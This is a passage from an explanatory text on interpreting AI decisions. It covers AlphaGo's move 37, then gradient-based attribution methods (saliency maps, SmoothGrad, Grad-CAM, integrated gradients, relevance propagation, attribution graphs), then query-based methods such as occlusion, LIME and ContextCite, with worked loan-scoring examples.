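The untried move overtakes its rival after about 49,500 simulations, and the search tries it for the first time. AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second, so this need not take long. The move's bonus then halves, because n has gone from 0 to 1, and how soon the search tries it again depends on the evaluations. If they average 0.20, nearly every further simulation goes to the new move. After about 49,500 more, it has more visits than the rival and becomes the move AlphaGo plays. If the first evaluation is −0.10, the search does not try the move again until about 660,000 simulations.

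The strength of the rival move also matters. If its Q were 0.50 instead of 0.10, AlphaGo would run about a million simulations before trying the untried move. An unlikely move is therefore most likely to be tried when the likely ones look mediocre. The real calculation would differ in detail, partly because AlphaGo rescales the policy network's probabilities before storing them as priors.

### What the program records

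Silver and colleagues use board diagrams to illustrate one of AlphaGo's decisions in an informal game against Fan Hui. The diagrams give the value network's estimate for each possible move, the averages from the search (once using only the value network and once using only rollouts), the policy network's probabilities, and the share of simulations that went to each move. A final diagram shows the most likely sequence of moves according to the search. Fan Hui replied with a different move, but in his comments after the game he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted.

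An investigator can learn from a record like this which alternatives the program examined, how extensively it searched each one, what it predicted would happen next, and whether its two methods of evaluation agreed.

It is unclear whether DeepMind ever published the same data for move 37. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is public, but it is only one of the many numbers in the diagrams. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that in September 2016 DeepMind released commentaries on all five games, written by Fan Hui and two stronger professionals, which include some of AlphaGo's assessments during play. Reconstructing the choice would take the priors, values and visit counts for P10 and its main alternatives; a running estimate of who was ahead would not be enough.

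The high value of move 37 could have come from the value network or from the rollouts. Bailey argues that it must have come from the value network, because the rollout policy imitates humans and humans would not play there. But the search places the stone on P10 before the rollout begins, so human-like play from that position could also have shown that black was doing well. The missing data, separate averages for the value network and the rollouts like those in the published diagrams, would show which of the two gave the move a high value.

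Even a complete record could show only that the value network gave high values to positions after P10, not why it did. The reason lies in the network's weights, where meaning is spread over many units. What Winfield said about AlphaGo is true of its value network.

### Whether chance decided the move

Bailey also concluded that AlphaGo was not bound to play move 37. She first considers whether another copy of AlphaGo, trained in the same way, would have played it. Training involved many random choices, such as which positions the network saw and which earlier version of itself it played against. A second copy might never have come across such moves in self-play and so might not have learned their value. This argument is convincing because copies of an image network that differ only in the random seed disagree about one photograph in six, and a Go position with several good moves leaves at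 least as much room for disagreement.

The second version is whether the same copy, facing the same position again, would have played P10 again. Bailey thinks it might not have, because AlphaGo samples moves at random during its search, and she found nothing in the paper to suggest that the value network evaluates every legal move at least once. The paper's details weaken both points. Inside the search tree, the program always takes the move with the highest Q + u, without sampling. Under the full formula for u, every legal move also gets tried if the search runs long enough, although AlphaGo's time was limited.

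The search is still partly random. Its rollouts are random, and the program turns or mirrors the board at random before each evaluation by a network. It also runs many simulations at once, so small differences in timing can affect their order. Most of this randomness averages out. For example, the mean of 50,000 independent rollouts typically varies by less than 0.005 on the scale from −1 to 1. Chance could therefore have determined the move only if AlphaGo rated another move almost as highly. Repeating the search from the same position a few hundred times would show how often the choice changes.

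### Later judgements of the move

Stronger programs have since analyzed the game. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) presents an analysis by KataGo, a freely available Go program, which would have played another exchange first and then the same point as AlphaGo. KataGo's main developer has since written that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search.

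The figures of 25% and one in ten thousand are compatible. AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict human players' moves, while KataGo's learned from the program's own games, so the difference mostly reflects how differently people and programs played. Move 37 is an ordinary candidate for a network trained the way KataGo's was.

The developer also thinks the move mattered less than its reputation suggests. KataGo's estimate of who was winning hardly changes over move 37 and the next few moves, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. If AlphaGo's evaluations of the options were as close together as KataGo's, chance could have played a part in its choice. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* also concludes that, in analytical terms, move 37 did not win the game, and cites an expert commentary that has Lee ahead at several later points, though Lee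 said he had never felt in the lead. The move may have mainly affected his nerves and his remaining time, since he had to play the last part of the game with one minute per move.

The developer doubts that anyone could give a useful verbal reason for the move. The sequences that follow it are not very complicated, and a good player can see what shapes they would produce. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be valuable 50 or 100 moves later, given everything else on the board. Professionals in 2016 had no sense that such an exchange could be good. If today's professionals do, he thinks they developed it by practising with programs and would struggle to put it into words. He suspects a verbal explanation would mostly satisfy curiosity without being the real reason.

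This is one person's opinion, but he knows the programs as well as anyone, and his point also applies to human experts. Professionals who say that a move "feels right" are relying on judgement formed over thousands of games, and their reasons may come afterwards. Unlike AlphaGo, they can at least answer questions about that judgement and compare the position with others that their listener knows.

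### What a heat map of the board would add

AlphaGo's record shows how P10 compared with other points, but not which of the 36 stones already on the board made P10 attractive. A heat map could show this. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a method for programs that play games. It builds on occlusion, which measures how the output changes when one part of the input, such as a chess piece, is removed at a time.

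A piece can matter to a position without having anything to do with the chosen move. If removing a knight changes the evaluation of every move, a simple occlusion map will highlight the knight whichever move the program plays. SARFA tries to filter such pieces out. It first converts the program's evaluations of all the moves into probabilities, and then computes two quantities for each piece. The first, d, is the amount by which the probability of the chosen move falls when the piece is gone. The second, K, measures how far the other moves keep their standing relative to one another. It is 1 if nothing changes among them and falls towards 0 as removing the piece reshuffles them. The score of the piece is

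S = 2dK / (d + K)

which is high only if both quantities are high. To take invented numbers again, suppose that removing either of two pieces lowers the probability of the chosen move from 0.6 to 0.2, so that d is 0.4 for both. If the first leaves the other moves as they were, K is 1 and its score is 0.57. If the second upsets them so much that K is 0.25, its score is only 0.31.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on chess puzzles. Its maps matched the pieces that experts had marked as important better than the maps from two earlier methods did. Chess players also solved puzzles more accurately with SARFA's maps than with the other maps or with none. This is good evidence that the maps can direct a player's attention to the right pieces. But a chess puzzle normally has one correct solution, and the experts could mark the important pieces because they already knew why it worked. There was no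 such expert explanation of move 37 to check a map against.

A heat map of move 37 would presumably mark the white stone at Q11, which was obviously relevant. It might also mark stones further away, which would tell a professional more. But it would not show why those stones made a fifth-line move better than a fourth-line one.

Anyone making a heat map of move 37 would also have to choose which part of AlphaGo to map. A map of the policy network would show which stones affected its prediction that a human would almost certainly not play the move. A map of the value network would be more relevant, but would leave out the search. Mapping the whole program would require repeating the search 36 times, removing a different stone each time. Removing a stone can also leave its neighbours open to capture, so the program would be evaluating a different fight rather than the same fight with less information.

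### Learning the reason from examples

People may be able to teach a reason that they can't put into words. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They searched the network's internal activity for concepts, represented as directions along which many units change together. They kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. For each concept, they collected chess positions in which it affected AlphaZero's choice of move.

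Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final positions than on the first. Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle, so the study is encouraging but not conclusive. It suggests that humans can learn to play moves that no human would have played before, and that examples can convey something that neither a record of the search nor a heat map contains.

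The method needs access to the network's internals and pupils who are already experts. A grandmaster who has learned a concept can use it, but may be no more able than AlphaZero to explain it to a beginner.

### What the case supports

Move 37 surprised the people watching because they expected AlphaGo to play like a strong human, and it had learned partly from games that no human had played. One of its creators said that even he and his colleagues had no idea what moves it would come up with. But people also surprise each other at Go, and they can surprise a program. In game four, Lee won after a move 78 that commentators called brilliant, and according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, AlphaGo's next move was a mistake. Superhuman Go programs also have unforeseen weaknesses. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* notes that some lose games by starting a ladder that does not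 work, although beginners learn to read these chases.

Winfield's remark is too strong if it means that nobody could find the cause of the move. A calculation produced the move, and DeepMind had recorded enough of it to look up the prior after the game. If a driverless car kept a comparable record, an investigator could find out whether its software had considered braking and how it had rated the alternatives.

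His remark is correct if it means that nobody could give a reason that a Go player could check and apply elsewhere. A judge would probably want a reason of that kind, and so would a refused loan applicant. They also have less evidence to examine than the spectators in Seoul did. A network that scores loans or reads X-rays usually runs once, without a search, so it leaves no list of alternatives and their expected consequences. In Go, the result of the game and analysis by stronger programs eventually gave people grounds to trust the move without understanding it, but a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

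## Heat maps computed from gradients

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute how a slight change in each feature would affect its output score. These heat maps use this gradient of the score with respect to the features, whereas training and adversarial examples use the gradient of the error. The simplest kind displays the gradient itself, and most other methods are attempts to fix a fault in a simpler one.

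### Saliency maps

In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the pixel affects the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. Close to any particular image, a linear function approximates the network's score for a class, and the weights of that function are the gradient. If S is the score and x is a pixel's value in one colour, the pixel's saliency is

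M = max |∂S/∂x|

where the maximum is over the pixel's red, green and blue values. The method takes a network, an image and a class, and returns one number per pixel, which is never negative. It is very fast because it needs only one backward pass, a calculation that works from the output back to the input.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the bright pixels in their saliency maps fell on the right object. They had trained their network only on labels for what the images showed, not where the objects were. They combined the maps with a program that groups pixels by colour, drew a box around each object, and entered the boxes in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winning entry, which was trained on marked object positions, had an error rate of 29.9%.

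Saliency maps ignore whether a pixel raises or lowers the score. They also measure how sensitive the score is to each input, which differs from how much that input contributed to the score. Suppose a bank's score is 0.01 times income in thousands minus 0.2 times the number of missed payments. The gradient is 0.01 for income and −0.2 for missed payments for every applicant, so a saliency map would mark missed payments as the more important feature even for someone who has never missed one.

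### Gradient times input

The obvious remedy is to multiply each feature's gradient by its value:

A = x · ∂S/∂x

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and no missed payments now gets 0.4 for income and 0 for missed payments. With three missed payments, the second number would be −0.6. In a linear model, these products are the terms the model adds up, so they are a reasonable definition of contribution. They also keep their signs, and they don't change if the bank measures income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds.

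Multiplying the gradient by the input works less well on images. A pixel with a value of 0 always gets a score of 0, whatever its gradient. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if 0 stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Multiplying by the image also makes maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself, since an edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

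### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that seem irrelevant. To find out why, Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photograph into a version that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Many networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. The gradient can jump when one of these units switches on or off.

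SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map M for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

Noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest results, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. With 50 copies, the resulting map is the same size as before but takes about 50 times as much computation.

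Smilkov and colleagues looked at maps for 200 images and found SmoothGrad's more coherent than those of two other methods. This is weak evidence, because a map can look coherent without reflecting the network. One way to test whether it does is to randomise the network's weights and check whether the map changes. They also acknowledge that the speckle might be accurate, since the scattered pixels could matter to the network. This is quite plausible, because adversarial examples use the same kind of raw gradient and do change the output. A plain saliency map may therefore correctly show the effect of tiny changes to one image, while SmoothGrad shows the average effect of such changes across similar images.

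The noise can also push dark or bright pixels outside the valid range, so the network receives values that no photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to this problem, putting the proportion as high as 12.62%, and proposes a way to choose the noise that reduces the problem.

How a map looks also depends on display settings, so two people could draw noticeably different maps from the same gradients. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless the software caps them, the map may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile. They also found that ignoring the sign gave clearer maps for photographs, where a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. The sign is informative for white digits on black.

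### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps often fail to distinguish between classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" can be nearly identical, even though they are meant to explain different scores. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by using a later layer of the network instead of the pixels.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns. Each layer produces a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern is present at each position. The method usually takes the last of these layers, where the patterns are more like parts of objects than edges. It first computes a weight for each channel k, by averaging the gradient of the class score y over all Z positions in the channel's grid A:

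αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ

It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ)

Suppose one channel responds to striped fur and has a weight of 0.6 for "cat", while another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.5. At a position on the cat, the channels have values of 5 and 2, so the weighted total is 3 − 1 = 2. At a position on the dog, they have values of 1 and 4, and the total of −1.4 is set to 0, so the heat map highlights only the cat.

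On a standard test of locating objects with the network VGG-16, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.51% with one guess, compared with 61.12% for the method of Simonyan and colleagues. The network mislabeled 30.38% of the images, so neither method's error rate could have been close to zero.

The resulting map is coarse. In VGG-16 it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. This is enough to distinguish a cat from a dog, but not to show whether the stripes or the ears mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiply the map by a detailed pixel-level map and call the combination Guided Grad-CAM. The result is sharp and covers the right animal, but its fine detail comes from the pixel-level map, which is almost the same for both animals.

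Because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, a doctor who sees its map for pneumonia cannot tell which areas of the X-ray counted against the diagnosis. Those may be the areas she most wants to check.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A feature can be decisive and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU unit:

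f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so a saliency map and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, even though x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. If x were an applicant's income, as a fraction of the income that fully satisfies the bank, both methods would give a well-paid applicant's income a score of 0, as if it had not affected her approval.

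SmoothGrad hardly helps. If x ranges from 0 to 2, the recommended noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4, which seldom moves x from 2 to below 1. Even at 0.4, the average gradient is only about 0.006.

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way. The attribution of feature i is

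Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and x gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output.

This is an example of completeness, the property that the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of every feature's gradient times that feature's small change, and adding up all the steps gives the total change. Completeness matters most when the size of the score has consequences, as in an insurance premium, because it lets the company account for the whole amount.

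Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. In the example, five equally spaced points that end at x = 2 give 0.8, and 21 points give 0.95. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They recommend comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′) and adding points if they differ. This check detects errors in the arithmetic, but it cannot show whether the method divided the total fairly among the features.

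The maps have helped developers find faults. They showed that a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they require was using the name "charles" as a shortcut for identifying yes-or-no questions. In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the network's design.

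They chose the method for its mathematical properties because they could not find a test that distinguished a bad map from a badly behaved network. Besides completeness, they wanted networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions, and features that play identical roles to receive equal shares. Averaging the gradient along a curved path would also satisfy completeness, but they argued that only a straight line treats identical features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four new results in which different sets of properties single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

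Even so, nobody has to accept those properties. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, whose values are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because only the smaller feature affects the output along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the features can be added, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is "somewhat subjective".

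### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline can change an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function f = x₁x₂, with both features equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the second feature all the credit, because the first has the same value in the baseline and the input. Both results are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines.

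For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline, because it contains no objects and the network's scores for it are close to zero. But a black pixel then equals its baseline and gets an attribution of 0, so the black ball is again missing from the heat map. This could matter in medicine, because air looks dark on a chest X-ray and a black baseline gives the darkest areas little or no attribution. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace each word's numerical code with a row of zeros, which does not correspond to any real word, though they found that it works well.

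A loan application has no equivalent of a black picture to serve as the baseline. Suppose each thousand of income adds 0.01 to a score, and a woman who earns 30,000 is refused. Compared with an income of zero, hers contributed +0.3. Compared with an average income of 40,000, it contributed −0.1. The bank could truthfully tell her that her income helped or that it hurt, and she could not evaluate either statement without knowing the baseline. The average seems more useful to her, since nobody expects a bank to lend to people with no income, but the method gives no reason to prefer it.

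### A more stable version

Integrated gradients averages out some of the noise in the gradient, but a change to the image that nobody would notice can still alter the map drastically while the prediction stays the same. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a refinement called ERIG. It follows the same line from the baseline to the input, but at each step it takes the change in the output and divides it among the features in shares that add up to 1. The share of feature i is

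wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where g is the gradient at that point and τ is a setting that controls how even the shares are. A large τ makes them nearly equal, so a sudden spike in one pixel's gradient has less effect. Myana and colleagues found that a τ of 3 worked well for several networks.

They tested ERIG on 11 networks and two collections of photographs, and compared it with the next-best method on each measure.

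| What they measured | Average result for ERIG |
|---|---|
| Whether adding or removing the highest-ranked pixels changes the output | About equal (+0.44% on ImageNet) |
| Overlap between the map and the object | About 24% better |
| Change in the map when the image changes slightly | About 47 times smaller |

ERIG's gain in stability is less impressive than it looks. Two of the three stability measures use the absolute change in the map, which favours a method that produces small numbers. On the third, which divides that change by the size of the map, ERIG's advantage on ImageNet ranged from 1.4 to about 13 times, depending on the network. A map can also be stable because it contains little information. With a very large τ, for example, every pixel would get the same score, and the map would hardly ever change.

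Unlike integrated gradients, ERIG also gives some credit to features that the network does not use, because its shares are always above zero. If we add an unused second feature to the saturation example and set τ to 3, ERIG assigns 0.58 to x and 0.42 to the unused feature, whereas integrated gradients assigns 1 and 0. The ranking is still correct, which may be enough for finding an object in a photograph, but crediting an unused feature would not be acceptable in a letter that tells an applicant how much each fact counted. Myana and colleagues themselves warn that stability and low noise do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

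### Relevance propagation

Integrated gradients is slow for large networks because every point on the line requires its own backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which researchers first developed for the pixels of image classifiers, needs only one. It starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. The most basic way of dividing it is the ε rule:

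Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] · Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of a unit in the earlier layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to unit j in the later layer, and zⱼ is the sum that unit j computed. The small number ε prevents division by zero. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a sum of 4, and the unit that computed the sum has a relevance of 0.8, the two units receive 0.6 and 0.2. A ReLU passes its relevance back unchanged. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what ε and the network's added constants absorb. The relevance that reaches each input feature is that feature's score.

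Sundararajan and colleagues list relevance propagation among the methods that deal with saturation, but the ε rule fails on their example. At x = 2, the ReLU unit has a value of 0 and the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant, so the constant receives all the relevance and x gets none. This is expected because, as Sarpong and Commey note, the ε rule gives the same scores as gradient times input on ReLU networks without constants. The main advantage of relevance propagation is that researchers can use different rules for different layers, including rules that reduce noise.

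That freedom also means that the result can depend on how somebody wrote the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always produce the same output:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both outputs are 1. Suppose the rule divides relevance among the inputs only and leaves out the constants. In the first network, the inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the sum, so they receive relevance of 1.5 and −0.5. The second network subtracts 1 earlier, so the inputs contribute 2 and −1 and receive relevance of 2 and −1. Two banks could therefore use the same scoring function and give the same applicant different explanations. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

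### From pixels to words

A heat map of a text colours words, or parts of words, instead of pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues made such maps for a translation network. When it translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, the map for "Morgen" mostly marked "morning". The calculation needed 100 to 1,000 points on the line, more than for their image networks.

Most current language models are transformers, which are harder to map. In a transformer, each token receives information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention, which computes a weight for each of the other tokens and takes a weighted average of their contents. People have displayed these weights as heat maps, but the weights are not specific to the word the model produces, and they leave out the rest of the network, which stores much of the model's factual knowledge.

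Relevance propagation includes the rest of the network, but its standard rules do not suit attention. The attention weights come from softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The network then multiplies these weights by contents that also depend on the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted relevance propagation to transformers to find which parts of the attention mechanism mattered, but did not trace relevance back to the words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions that followed it left out the layers between the attention steps.

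Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived separate rules for softmax and for the multiplication. If softmax receives a list of numbers x and returns the shares s, the relevance of the i-th number is

Rᵢ(before) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · ΣⱼRⱼ)

where the relevances on the right are those of the shares. The rule lets some relevance disappear on the way. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by pointing out that softmax returns equal shares even if every input is zero, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. Earlier methods forced the total to stay constant, which could make the numbers unstable.

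The method takes a text and one token of the model's output, and gives each token of the text a positive or negative score. This takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and report that its scores were more faithful than those of the alternatives and that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad did poorly on large transformers. These are the developers' own tests, but other researchers have adopted the method. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for example, uses its rules to score tokens while a model is running. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a closely related version, the input times a modified gradient, to forecasting models.

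AttnLRP also assigns relevance to the units inside the network. The model completed the prompt "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". Achtibat and colleagues used the relevance scores to find units connected with cold, dry climates and sweets. They could change the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by disabling or activating such units. This intervention is better evidence than a plausible heat map because it shows that the units affect the answer.

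### Attribution graphs

A heat map of a prompt shows which words mattered, but not what the model did with them. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method that traces influence through the steps between the prompt and the output. *Circuit Tracing* describes a replacement model that substitutes a more interpretable component for the layers between the attention steps. A single unit in the original layers often responds to several unrelated things, so the replacement uses a large set of internal features instead. Only a few are active at a time, and ideally each has one meaning a person can name.

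The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of points and connecting lines. According to the documentation for *circuit-tracer*, a software package that implements the method, the points are tokens of the prompt, internal features, possible output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. Each line has a number for the direct effect of one point on another. To compute these numbers, the researchers hold the attention weights and some scaling factors fixed at the values they had for the prompt. The summary in *Paper of the Day* explains that this makes all the interactions between features linear. Each direct effect is then a value times a weight, as in the bank's linear score. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

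Anthropic's researchers reported that, in their own judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even the successful graphs showed only part of what the model did. According to notes in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Users can test a graph by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as the graph implies. With a success rate of about one in four, someone investigating a high-stakes decision could not rely on getting a usable graph for the case in dispute.

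### Access to the network

All these methods need access to the network's internals. Saliency maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need the gradient, which software computes from the weights. Grad-CAM also needs the values in a particular layer, and relevance propagation and attribution graphs need the values in many layers. A network's developer has this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing attribution graphs of models whose weights are public.

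A refused applicant knows only her own details and the decision. Her bank may not know much more if it sends applications to another company's model and receives scores. Neither can compute a gradient exactly, but the bank can alter an applicant's details, resubmit them and see how the score changes.

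## Scores computed by changing the inputs

Suppose a bank sends its loan applications to another company's model, which uses two facts about each applicant: whether she has a stable income (I) and whether her debt is low (J), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model computes

score = 20 + 30I + 10J + 20IJ

and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 60. The last term is an interaction. Because of it, low debt adds 10 points for an applicant without a stable income and 30 points for one with a stable income.

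| Applicant | Stable income | Low debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 80 | approved |
| B | 1 | 0 | 50 | refused |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 | refused |
| D | 0 | 1 | 30 | refused |

The bank cannot see the formula, but with two features it can submit all four combinations and make this table, which is a better explanation than any attribution. With 20 features, it would have far too many combinations to submit, and nobody could read the resulting table. Query-based attribution methods therefore summarise the combinations with one number per feature.

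### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time and measures how much the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to check whether a network recognised the objects in photographs or relied on their surroundings. They slid a grey square across each image and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at every position. Plotting these probabilities as colours produces a heat map.

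In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply. If the ball was still visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest pattern in a late layer was the lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended more on a wheel, so the strongest pattern did not show which part of the car mattered most to the classification.

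In the loan example, removing a feature means setting it to 0. Applicant A's score falls from 80 to 30 without her stable income and from 80 to 50 without her low debt, so occlusion assigns 50 points to income and 30 to debt. These add up to 80, although A scores only 60 points more than C, who has neither feature. The 20 points from the interaction disappear whichever feature the bank removes, so occlusion counts them twice.

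Occlusion makes the opposite error when features duplicate each other. If either of two facts is enough for a high score, removing just one leaves the score unchanged, so both get 0. This could easily happen with Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays, where most regions were each enough to identify the hospital. An occlusion map might be almost blank even if the network relied heavily on the hospital.

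The result can also depend on what covers the image, since the network may respond to the grey square itself. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant that uses a patch of random pixels instead.

### LIME

Finding out what features do together requires removing several at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that does this at random, called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It first divides the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the input, each with a random set of pieces missing, and runs the model on all of them. Finally, it fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

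Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f(z) is the original model's output for copy z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is larger for copies that resemble the original input. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The user also limits the number of pieces in the linear model, to keep it readable. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution.

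Applicant A has only four possible copies. Suppose each missing feature multiplies a copy's weight by w, so A's own application has weight 1, the two copies missing one feature have weight w, and the copy missing both has weight w². The best linear fit then gives stable income a score of 50 − 20w/(1 + w) and low debt a score of 30 − 20w/(1 + w).

| Weight w | Stable income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
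| 1 (all copies count equally) | 40 | 20 |
| 1/4 | 46 | 26 |
| Close to 0 | 50 | 30 |

The last row is the same as the occlusion result. The user chooses σ, which determines w, and nothing in the bank's model makes one choice correct.

LIME is good at exposing shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted internet posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier labeled 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that for one post it had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy could not have revealed this reliance, because the test posts contained the same pattern.

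Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME cannot explain an output that depends on the whole picture, such as the label "retro" for every sepia photograph. A linear model may also fit badly even close to the original input. With equal weights, for example, the best linear fit misses each of the four loan scores by 5 points. But LIME can measure this misfit, and the user can report it with the explanation.

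Because the copies are random, two runs on the same application can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users should not ignore. Using more copies reduces the variation but takes longer. On a laptop in 2016, 5,000 copies took under three seconds with a model of 1,000 decision trees, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

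### Passages behind a language model's answer

A language model often answers a question from documents supplied with it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses an approach much like LIME's to find the sentences that led to a particular statement. It makes copies of the documents, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half. For each copy, it computes the probability p that the model would produce the original statement. It then fits a linear model to log(p/(1 − p)), which is easier to fit than p because it has no upper or lower limit. All copies count equally, and the fitting procedure sets most sentences' scores to zero.

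This last step keeps the amount of computation low. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, the documents contained 98 sentences, but 32 copies were enough. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections, using two small language models. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the probability of the statement fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 copies, ContextCite did at least as well as attention weights, gradients, wording similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights came close on one model but did poorly on the other.

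Random removal should also handle repeated information better than occlusion. If two sentences state the same fact, removing only one has little effect, but random removal drops both from about a quarter of the copies.

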